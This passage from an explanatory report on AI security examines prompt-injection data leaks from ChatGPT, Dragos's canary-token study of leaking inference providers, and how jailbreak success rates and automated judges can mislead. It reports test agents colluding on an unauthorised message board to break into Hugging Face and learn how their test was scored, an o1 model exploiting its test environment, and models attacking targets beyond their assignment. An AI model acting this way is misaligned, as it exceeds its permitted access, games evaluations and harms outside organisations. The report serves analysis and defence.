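| ZombieAgent | Connected services such as Gmail, Outlook, Google Drive and GitHub | OpenAI fixed it in mid-December 2025, after Babo reported it in September |
| DNS leak | Information in the user's conversations | OpenAI patched it on 20 February 2026 |
| Shared internal service | The conversation and any connected service; Check Point retrieved email from Gmail | OpenAI closed this route |

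Neither Infosecurity Magazine nor TechRadar's article on the shared service reports that criminals used these flaws. The demonstrations of the flaws also provide no estimate of how many users, if any, lost data.

The repairs also seem narrower than the problem. Each time, OpenAI blocked one route for sending data out, but the model could still follow a stranger's instructions, and researchers found another route. When the hospital checks whether its assistant can send information out, it should include every lookup and internal service the assistant can reach, as well as email.

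In March 2023, a software bug exposed some ChatGPT users' data. Some users could see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI also estimated that the bug may have exposed payment details, such as names, addresses and the last four digits of card numbers, for 1.2% of the paying subscribers active during a nine-hour period. Testing the language model could not have found this bug, because it was in software that stored users' data.

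The cloud security company Wiz also found evidence that attackers try prompt injection outside research. It set up decoy systems and recorded what attackers did to them. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes "blind" prompt injection, in which attackers put instructions in requests to AI agents, hoping the agents will carry them out. Decoys show what attackers attempt, but not how often they succeed against a company that is trying to stop them.

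### Dragos's two million planted secrets

The largest public measurement of leaks from AI services covers the companies that run the models. A customer's request may pass through a router, which chooses among many hosting companies, and then through a reseller before it reaches a model. Any of these companies may be able to read the request.

To test what happens to requests in transit, HD Moore, chief research officer at the industrial security company Dragos, and his team sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services from July to November 2026. Each prompt contained canary tokens, traceable items that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. Some were web links, and others were working keys to empty accounts on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud platform. According to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, Moore sent each secret in only one request to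 one provider, so when someone used a key, he knew which request they had seen. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports three breaches of providers, stolen prompts and ignored privacy settings.

In the largest breach, an attacker stole every request that Dragos sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October, including a couple of hundred AWS keys. The attacker tried some of the keys within hours, searched the accounts for more passwords and tried to create new users to keep access. Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, reports tens of thousands of calls to AWS made with the bait keys.

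The provider had rejected some of the stolen requests before any model ran, so Dragos infers that the attacker was copying requests as they arrived. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* points out that, if so, a customer's privacy setting could not have protected these requests, because they were stolen before it applied. The setting, usually called Zero Data Retention, is supposed to stop the provider from storing requests. Some of the requests stolen in the other two breaches had it turned on.

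Other leaks required no break-in. On one marketplace for AI services, sellers offered models at the lowest price and logged what customers sent. To find out where such leaks occurred, Moore sent identical requests to the same model through different resellers and watched which of the secrets in them people used. One person on a home connection in France tried to log in by hand with passwords from two of the prompts.

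Dragos also sent prompts containing planted links to models from an unnamed Chinese AI laboratory. From July to October, the laboratory opened the links in over half of these prompts, including about two-thirds of those marked for no data collection or no retention. The automated system that opened these links also opened links from prompts that Dragos had sent to US hosting companies offering the laboratory's models.

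Someone posted a link in a workplace chat 24 days after Dragos had sent it in a prompt, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it. Dragos had told the provider only the first eight characters of the link. KBY Technologies concludes that whoever shared it was reading a stored copy. The delay matters because opening a link soon after a prompt arrives does not prove that anyone stored the prompt.

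### What the companies admitted and what remains unknown

*Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (OpenRouter, 2026) reports that OpenRouter, a large router, responded to the findings by removing three providers and withdrawing the Zero Data Retention label from 125 endpoints, some of them as a precaution. OpenRouter said the findings did not show a breach of its own systems.

OpenRouter's notice links to announcements from Together AI, Phala and Novita but does not name the removed companies. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* identifies these three as the companies OpenRouter removed. Dragos has not named the three providers in its findings either, so the lists may differ.

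According to ENTER.CO, the three announcements describe quite different failures:

- At Together AI, an AI coding agent exposed a password-like credential on GitHub. An outsider used it to download samples of stored prompts from June and July.
- At Phala, an attacker took over a server that was processing requests on 21 and 22 October, and possibly until 8 November.
- At Novita, a routing mistake sent some requests for models from the Chinese developer MiniMax to MiniMax itself, from 28 May to 11 November.

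These admissions make it much harder to dismiss the experiment as a security company's advertising. They also suggest that stopping intruders is only part of the task, since Novita's requests went to the wrong company with no intruder involved.

Dragos's figures don't reliably show how often prompts leak. A couple of hundred keys were stolen in nearly two million requests, or about one in 10,000, but one provider lost everything Dragos sent it at certain times, and others may have lost nothing. Techno-Science stresses that the experiment used invented secrets and doesn't show that all AI providers disclose conversations.

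This method also misses some leaks, because a canary reveals a leak only if whoever reads it also uses it. The method would not detect someone who stole a clinician's prompt and only read the patient's diagnosis. Dragos says the attackers almost certainly copied real customers' requests too, since the providers handled them alongside the bait. That inference is convincing, but it does not identify anyone who was harmed.

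Moore recommends that customers run models themselves or deal directly with a major provider. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that he also suggests software that removes passwords and keys from prompts before they are sent. Such software looks for known formats, so it would protect the hospital's passwords better than its patients' medical histories.

The readmission model avoids this risk only because the hospital runs the model itself. If the hospital paid an outside company to calculate the scores, that company and its suppliers would receive patient records too. Generative systems are more exposed in practice because few organisations can run the largest models themselves, and because people paste whole letters and programs into prompts.

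Prompts can also end up in training data. Truffle Security's *Scanning 7.6 petabytes of AI training data for secrets* describes a working AWS key that belonged to a Brazilian lending company. Someone had pasted code containing the key into a chatbot, and the conversation became part of LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public research collection of a million chatbot conversations. Other people had copied it about 18 times. Truffle Security also found 11,496 working keys to AI companies' services in 1,210 datasets. A model trained on such data might memorise a key, but anyone can get the key directly from the public dataset.

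### Agents that attacked real organisations

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. Many of them worked together to break into Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models. No outsider had planted instructions, and nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack the company.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation in August. It found that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack. METR concluded that the attack seemed to be aimed mainly at finding out how the test's scoring program worked, and less at stealing the answers.

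OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack on Hugging Face to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI determined that its agents had probably been responsible.

The agents broke into real computers, although they were taking a test and were not part of a product. The incident therefore harmed an organisation, but it doesn't show how often a customer's agent would do the same. The UK AI Security Institute's simulations are better suited to measuring that. The Next Web reported in September that an early version of GPT-6 Astra, with its cyber safeguards off, had attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs.

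Anthropic's three break-ins similarly began in security tests that the company had set up incorrectly, some as early as April. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that one model, Mythos 5, had published a malicious software package that then ran on 15 systems. In September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites over the summer.

The same failure in the hospital would probably look more ordinary. A clinician might ask the assistant to find a test result that its search tool cannot reach. If an administrator had once emailed a password, the assistant might find it and log in to the laboratory's system, completing the task by breaking a rule that nobody had thought to state. Strict permissions would prevent this only if there were no usable passwords in the inbox.

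Generative systems can also harm customers by giving them wrong answers. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay Jake Moffatt about 800 Canadian dollars because the airline's chatbot had wrongly told him that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. The case is rare among reported chatbot failures because a tribunal examined the facts.

### Which failures researchers had predicted

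Researchers had described most of these methods before the incidents. In 2001, Nalini Ratha and others listed the points where an attacker could deceive a biometric system, and one attack they described was sending it recorded data instead of a live reading. The tax fraudsters did this about 17 years later. Blaine Nelson and others poisoned a spam filter in a 2008 demonstration, though their attack made the filter block legitimate messages, whereas Gmail's attackers wanted it to let spam through.

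Kai Greshake and others described indirect prompt injection in February 2023, including its use to steal data from assistants that read email. The later flaws in ChatGPT were new ways to carry out this attack, and OpenAI's repairs show that a known type of attack can still be hard to remove.

The lists that red teams use cover the Dragos findings less evenly. The supply chain row in the NIST index contains only model poisoning, so a team that relied on that row would not check whether a hosting company was leaking prompts. OWASP AI Exchange includes leaks of input data but lists them among conventional security threats, which a team hired to test a model might leave to someone else.

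The Hugging Face break-in had a small precedent. In 2024, OpenAI described a security test in which the program that its o1 model was supposed to attack had failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a badly configured service that controlled the test environment, and used it to start a new copy of the program in a way that revealed the answer. The model did not reach an outside organisation. OpenAI therefore knew that a model might attack the test itself, but this case gave little reason to expect that hundreds of supposedly separate agents would cooperate.

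The NIST catalogue would not have helped much here, because it covers attacks by people and no attacker was directing these agents. For Hugging Face, however, the break-in was like any other attack, and conventional defences against intruders applied.

### Why the absence of reports is weak evidence

The three hosting providers in Dragos's experiment did not know about their breaches until Dragos told them, although the first dated from mid-July. Without the planted keys, the public record for those months might have contained no breaches.

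Victims often lack the records to see what attackers did. Krebs on Security's *A Single Cloud Compromise Can Feed an Army of AI Sex Bots* (2024) describes criminals who used organisations' stolen AWS credentials to run language models. None of the organisations had switched on full logging, and the default logs left out prompts and answers. The security company Permiso then deliberately leaked one of its own keys with logging on. Within minutes, someone was using it for a sexual chat service that relied on jailbreaks, and the service made more than 75,000 successful requests in two days.

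Some companies know they were affected but don't disclose it publicly. OpenRouter notes that not all the affected providers have posted about their incidents. A company may have to notify its customers or a regulator but not the public, so a patient whose letter passed through four companies may not be told, because they may not be a customer of any of them.

Suppose criminals successfully carry out one kind of attack 50 times in a year, and each attack has a 2% chance of becoming public. The chance that none becomes public is about 36%, so a hospital could conclude very little from a year without reports. With 500 attacks, that chance falls to about 0.004%. A lack of reports can therefore be evidence that an attack is not extremely common, if there is a reasonable estimate of how often victims notice attacks and disclose them.

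That estimate is probably lowest for attacks on predictive systems. A stolen key leaves a record when someone uses it, and a forwarded letter may remain in the assistant's sent messages. But if a clinic altered a patient's record to lower her readmission score, the score would look plausible to the hospital, and no nurse would telephone her. If she later fell ill, her case would look like one of the readmissions the model normally misses.

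## What practitioners say and how far red-team figures can be trusted

Companies that don't publicly report attacks on their systems may still describe them to researchers in confidence. Interviews and questionnaires can therefore fill some gaps in the public record, but people can report only what they have noticed and are willing to admit.

### Early interviews about predictive systems

Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed 28 organisations, most of them based in the United States or Europe, for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020). At each one, they spoke to a machine learning developer and to someone responsible for security. Ten of the organisations were cybersecurity companies, so the interviewees probably knew more about attacks than people at most businesses did.

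All 28 organizations said that AI security mattered to their business. But only five had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools. Many security analysts assumed that popular programming toolkits such as TensorFlow already resisted these attacks.

The researchers asked each organisation to pick the attack that would affect it most. Ten picked poisoning, six model theft, four model inversion, four backdoors, three membership inference and two evasion. These add up to 29, one more than the number of organisations. Nobody picked the supply chain or a malicious AI provider, although several AI providers have since leaked customers' data. Each organisation could name only one attack, so some may still have worried about the ones nobody picked.

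Poisoning may have ranked first because of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to post offensive messages in 2016. One financial company mentioned Tay by name. Tay was a generative system, so its failure is weak evidence about the risk to a model that scores patients.

According to *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026), Franziska Boenisch and others interviewed 72 practitioners and found low awareness of security and privacy threats, because companies prioritized making their products work. In 2022 Kathrin Grosse and others published a questionnaire survey of 139 practitioners, which found that prior knowledge of machine learning security influenced how people perceived the threats, so their answers partly reflect their training as well as the danger itself.

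### European developers on privacy

For *We are not Future-ready* (2025), Klymenko, Meisenbacher and colleagues interviewed 25 developers from 12 European countries between June and August 2024. The interviews covered language models, image generators and models that handle several kinds of data. Each developer ranked five privacy risks by urgency.

| Risk | Ranked first by | Ranked last by | Average rank |
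|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse, such as deepfakes | 7 | 5 | 2.72 |
| Poor management of training data | 7 | 4 | 2.76 |
| Memorisation and leakage | 7 | 6 | 3.00 |
| Unintended use of prompts and user data | 3 | 6 | 3.24 |
| Inference and inversion attacks | 1 | 4 | 3.28 |

The 25 developers produced 23 different rankings of the five risks, about as many as we would expect if each had picked one of the 120 possible rankings at random. Random ranking would also often produce average ranks at least as far apart as these. The table is therefore poor evidence that developers as a group consider any of these risks more urgent than the others.

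Developers gave different reasons for their rankings. Some put data management first because mistakes there cause other problems, while one put it last because companies already know how to do it. Several considered inference attacks less urgent because they take skill to carry out. So a developer could rank a serious risk low because it seemed solved or unlikely.

The developers Klymenko and colleagues interviewed had heard of most of the 19 protective techniques they were shown, but reported using few beyond familiar ones such as anonymisation. The researchers suggest that awareness has grown since the study by Boenisch and others, but the comparison is weak because the newer study's participants received the interview questions in advance, and 13 of the 25 had doctorates.

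### The people who build red-team datasets

Many red-team figures depend on published collections of harmful requests. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 people who create or reuse such collections. Fifteen were PhD students and only three worked in industry. The researchers recruited them through public datasets and papers, so the interviews may not reflect how professional red teams work in private.

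Nineteen of the 22 worked on single exchanges, in which a model receives one request and gives one answer. They seldom considered who might be asking or in what setting. For example, telling someone the maximum dose of a painkiller may be fine if they are a nurse but dangerous if they are a teenager who has just written about self-harm. A dataset that contains only the question doesn't show which of them is asking.

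Participants who reused a dataset usually adopted its definition of harm. One prioritized illegal activities over fake news about celebrities because they seemed more serious. Another removed 100 prompts from a standard collection because he disagreed with its view of copyright. A third struggled to decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law differed between his home country and the one where he worked. None of the 22 participants had worked with experts from outside computer science specifically on red teaming.

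Interviews like these are good evidence of what people know, how they make decisions and what they find difficult. They are weaker evidence of what people do, since a developer may not want to admit that a product lacks basic protections. They are weaker still as evidence of how often attacks happen. Kumar and colleagues found that most security engineers could not detect attacks on machine learning, so an organisation that reported none might have missed them.

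### How repeated attempts raise the success rate

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out that an attack success rate is usually the share of goals that the attacker achieved, not the share of attacks that worked. A goal might be to obtain instructions for building a phishing website. One team may try each goal once, while another tries it hundreds of times and counts a success if any attempt works.

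Repeating the same attack raises its measured success rate, just as repeated tries raise the chance of extracting a memorised passage. If the tries are independent, an attack that works 5% of the time has a success rate of 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, when at least one success in ten tries counts. With 50 tries, the rate is about 92%.

This calculation assumes that every goal is equally difficult. If the attack always works for 5 goals out of 100 and never for the rest, its success rate is 5% however many times the team tries each goal. If it works 10% of the time for half of the goals and never for the other half, its success rate is 5% with one try per goal and about 33% with ten. Nobody can convert one team's figure into another's without knowing how often the attack worked for each goal.

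Chouldechova and colleagues found this problem in a well-known comparison of two attacks on a Llama 2 model. The reported success rate was 89% for an attack that varied the model's settings and 31% for one that added an optimised string of text to the request. But the first attack had 392 tries at each goal, while the second had one. An attack that works only 1% of the time has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries.

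They then tested how much of the first attack's success came from repetition, partly by varying the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. The success rate for a single try stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the rate for the best of 49 tries rose with the temperature because more requests had at least a small chance of success. As an extreme example, suppose 20 of 100 requests always work and 80 never do. Both rates are then 20%. If all 100 requests instead work 20% of the time, the single-try rate is still 20%, but the best of 49 tries almost always succeeds.

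Repeating a request can succeed about as often as using an elaborate jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 ordinary requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each at a high temperature, without any jailbreak. The judge counted at least one answer as a success for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study of 17 jailbreaks, which also allowed about 50 attempts, the best scored 88% on this model and many scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that researchers should compare new jailbreaks with plain repetition.

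The number of attempts can also reverse a ranking. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026), an attack that repeatedly rewrites a request scored 32 percentage points higher than one that puts the request in a science fiction story. The rewriting attack could generate up to 25 answers for each goal, and the story attack only one. When both could generate at most five, the rewriting attack scored 50 points lower. The researchers had also reduced the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

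Counting the best of many attempts is reasonable if real attackers can retry, as a stranger emailing the hospital's assistant can. But the hospital should compare the resulting figure only with results for other assistants tested with the same number of attempts.

### How the judge changes the result

Automated judges can disagree about the same answers much more than Wan and colleagues found. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues tested eight attacks on three small open models, using 50 harmful requests and three kinds of judge. The first counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no standard refusal phrase. The second was a classifier trained on people's preferences between answers. The third was a language model, Qwen3, that rated how specific and convincing each answer was.

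| Attack | No refusal phrase | Classifier | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into languages with little training data | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Science fiction story | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion techniques | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

The translation attack ranked first of the eight under the first two judges and last under Qwen3. The researchers read 50 of one model's answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Such an answer contains no refusal but doesn't help anyone do harm, so the first judge's high score was mostly wrong for that model. For the other attacks it is less clear which judge was right, because nobody labelled the answers independently. Some of the differences may also come from how each method chose among several answers to the same request.

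A judge's mistakes affect the reported rate in a predictable way. If a is the true share of harmful answers, the expected reported rate is

TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful answers that it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless answers that it flags. Suppose 1% of an assistant's answers are harmful, and the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%. The reported rate of harmful answers is then 5.85%, nearly six times the true rate, and about 85% of the answers counted as successful attacks are harmless.

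A judge's false positives add up over repeated attempts. Even if an assistant never gives a harmful answer, a judge with a 5% false positive rate will wrongly flag at least one of ten answers about 40% of the time, provided its mistakes are independent. A real attack that works in 5% of single tries would get the same score over ten attempts.

Using the same judge for two assistants doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, half of each assistant's answers are harmful and the judge is right 80% of the time about both. Yet the judge is expected to label 60% of the first assistant's answers harmful and 46% of the second's, because it flags 90% of the first assistant's harmful answers and 30% of its harmless ones, but 76% and 16% of the second's. In a real case, one research team noticed that its judges often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for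 harm but rarely made that mistake with other models.

A red team can correct for such errors if people label a random sample of answers from each system. Rearranging the formula gives

a = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the assistant with a reported rate of 5.85%, this correction gives the true rate of 1%. But if the false positive rate estimated from the sample had been 4% instead of 5%, the result would be about 2.2%. When harm is rare, even the corrected figure is reliable only with a large and careful sample.

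Nguyen, Menon and colleagues also sent Llama 2 each of the 50 requests 100 times, without a jailbreak. After a single try, the score was 0% with all three judges. After 100 tries, it was 100% when any answer without a refusal phrase counted as a success, but 50% when Qwen3 was the judge. Some answers were incoherent or unrelated to the request. The experiment suggests that one refusal is weak evidence of safety, but without independent labels it can't show how often the model gave dangerous answers.

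### The choice of goals and system

Some requests used to test models for harmful output are not harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the 160 requests from the earlier study of 17 jailbreaks, which its designers had written to violate AI companies' rules. Some asked for tips on adult dating apps or how subscriptions to adult websites work. The researchers judged that only one of the ten requests about political activities would clearly lead to a violation of OpenAI's policy if the model answered it, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. The earlier study had nevertheless presented a success rate above 80% in this category as a failure of OpenAI's safeguards.

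If 30 of 100 test requests are harmless, an assistant that answers those 30 and refuses the other 70 has behaved perfectly, but its attack success rate is 30%. A developer could lower that rate by making the assistant refuse harmless requests, which would make it less useful and no safer.

The result also depends on which version of the system the team attacks, as Anthropic's widely varying rates for Opus 4.6 showed. Changing the system prompt, temperature or filters can alter the rate even if the underlying model stays the same.

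### Why membership inference is easier to compare

Researchers who study membership inference have largely agreed to report the true positive rate at a low false positive rate. They also know which records they used in training, so they don't need a judge to interpret the model's answers.

Two attacks on the same model are fairly easy to compare with this measure, but two models are harder to compare because the result also depends on the training data and the attacker's resources. At the same low false positive rate, LiRA detected more than three times the share of members on CIFAR-100 that it did on CIFAR-10. Likewise, a hospital with many unusual patients could get a worse result than another hospital that used the same training method.

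Chouldechova and colleagues drew on the precise definitions in this kind of security research. They recommend that red teams specify in advance what counts as success, which goals they will sample and what the attacker can do. They also recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each system and, where relevant, each attack. These steps would make more comparisons valid, but people would still disagree about what counts as harm.

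### The charge of security theatre

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) argued in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that companies and governments risked using red teaming as security theatre, which makes people feel safer without protecting them much. They examined 104 research papers and public accounts of six exercises, including tests of GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude.

All six exercises found problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision not to release the model. Only three produced public examples of harmful behaviour. The companies often gave few details of their repairs, so outsiders could not tell whether the repairs had worked. The exercises, all of which companies described as red teaming, also varied widely in effort. Some crowdworkers had 30 to 50 minutes for a task, whereas testing of two models lasted six or seven months.

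Feffer and colleagues also saw a conflict of interest. A company's own staff may be reluctant to recommend cancelling a release, while outsiders who would do so usually have no power to stop the release.

They objected to presenting red teaming, a vaguely defined activity, as an answer to every risk, but they did not conclude that it is useless. In every exercise, it revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. The evidence supports their objection, although all six exercises date from 2023 or earlier and the companies may have done more in private. The absence of cancelled releases is also ambiguous, because a company may be able to fix a flaw without cancelling the release.

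Many practitioners reply that the purpose of red teaming is to find failures, not to estimate how often they occur. Chouldechova and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, accept that an exercise can serve as an "existence proof" without measuring anything. Microsoft's red team also distinguishes its work from benchmarking. If a tester gets a hospital's email assistant to send one patient's results to a stranger, the hospital has a flaw to fix, however often the attack works.

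This is a good defence of red teaming as a search for flaws. It doesn't support a company's claim that a low attack success rate proves its product is safe, because that claim is about frequency. Practitioners have sometimes made broader claims, as when Kumar and colleagues wrote in 2020 that red teaming helps an organisation assess the likelihood of an attack. A red team can show how difficult an attack is for skilled people with a certain kind of access, but not how many criminals will try it.

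### What regulators ask for

A US executive order of October 2023 defined AI red teaming in much the same broad terms as Vassilev and colleagues, and required federal agencies to develop guidelines for it. Feffer and colleagues objected that the definition did not specify which risks red teams should look for, who should take part or what should happen to the findings. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

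The European Union's AI Act requires adversarial testing of general-purpose models that it classes as posing a systemic risk. It doesn't set a maximum attack success rate, which is sensible while these rates are so hard to compare. Developers may still want more guidance, since 14 of the 25 interviewed by Klymenko and colleagues called for better regulations, standards or guidelines. Eleven of them wanted better tools for finding and reducing privacy risks.

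European data protection law gives privacy tests a more specific role. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data but not to anonymous information, so a developer has much to gain from showing that a trained model is anonymous. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, issued an opinion on when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous.

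The opinion requires two likelihoods to be insignificant: that of extracting personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model, and that of obtaining such data through queries, deliberately or by accident. Authorities must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. They decide case by case, and the Board did not set a numerical threshold.

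A developer can support a claim that its model is anonymous with documents showing how it chose the training data and limited what the model retains, for example through differential privacy. It can also submit results from tests of membership and attribute inference, model inversion, reconstruction and the repetition of training data. The Board notes that passing these tests shows resistance only to the attacks tested. One successful extraction can therefore outweigh many failed attempts in judging whether a model is anonymous.

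Suppose the hospital wants to share its readmission model with another hospital and treat the model as anonymous. The Board requires the likelihood of a leak to be insignificant for every person in the data, so a low average success rate for membership inference would not be enough. The testers would have to look for patients like the woman with the rare combination of illnesses, whose records may be much easier to detect than most. They would also have to consider who could realistically attack the model. An outsider with no login and no similar records poses little threat to her, but the other hospital's staff would have the model and records of similar patients.
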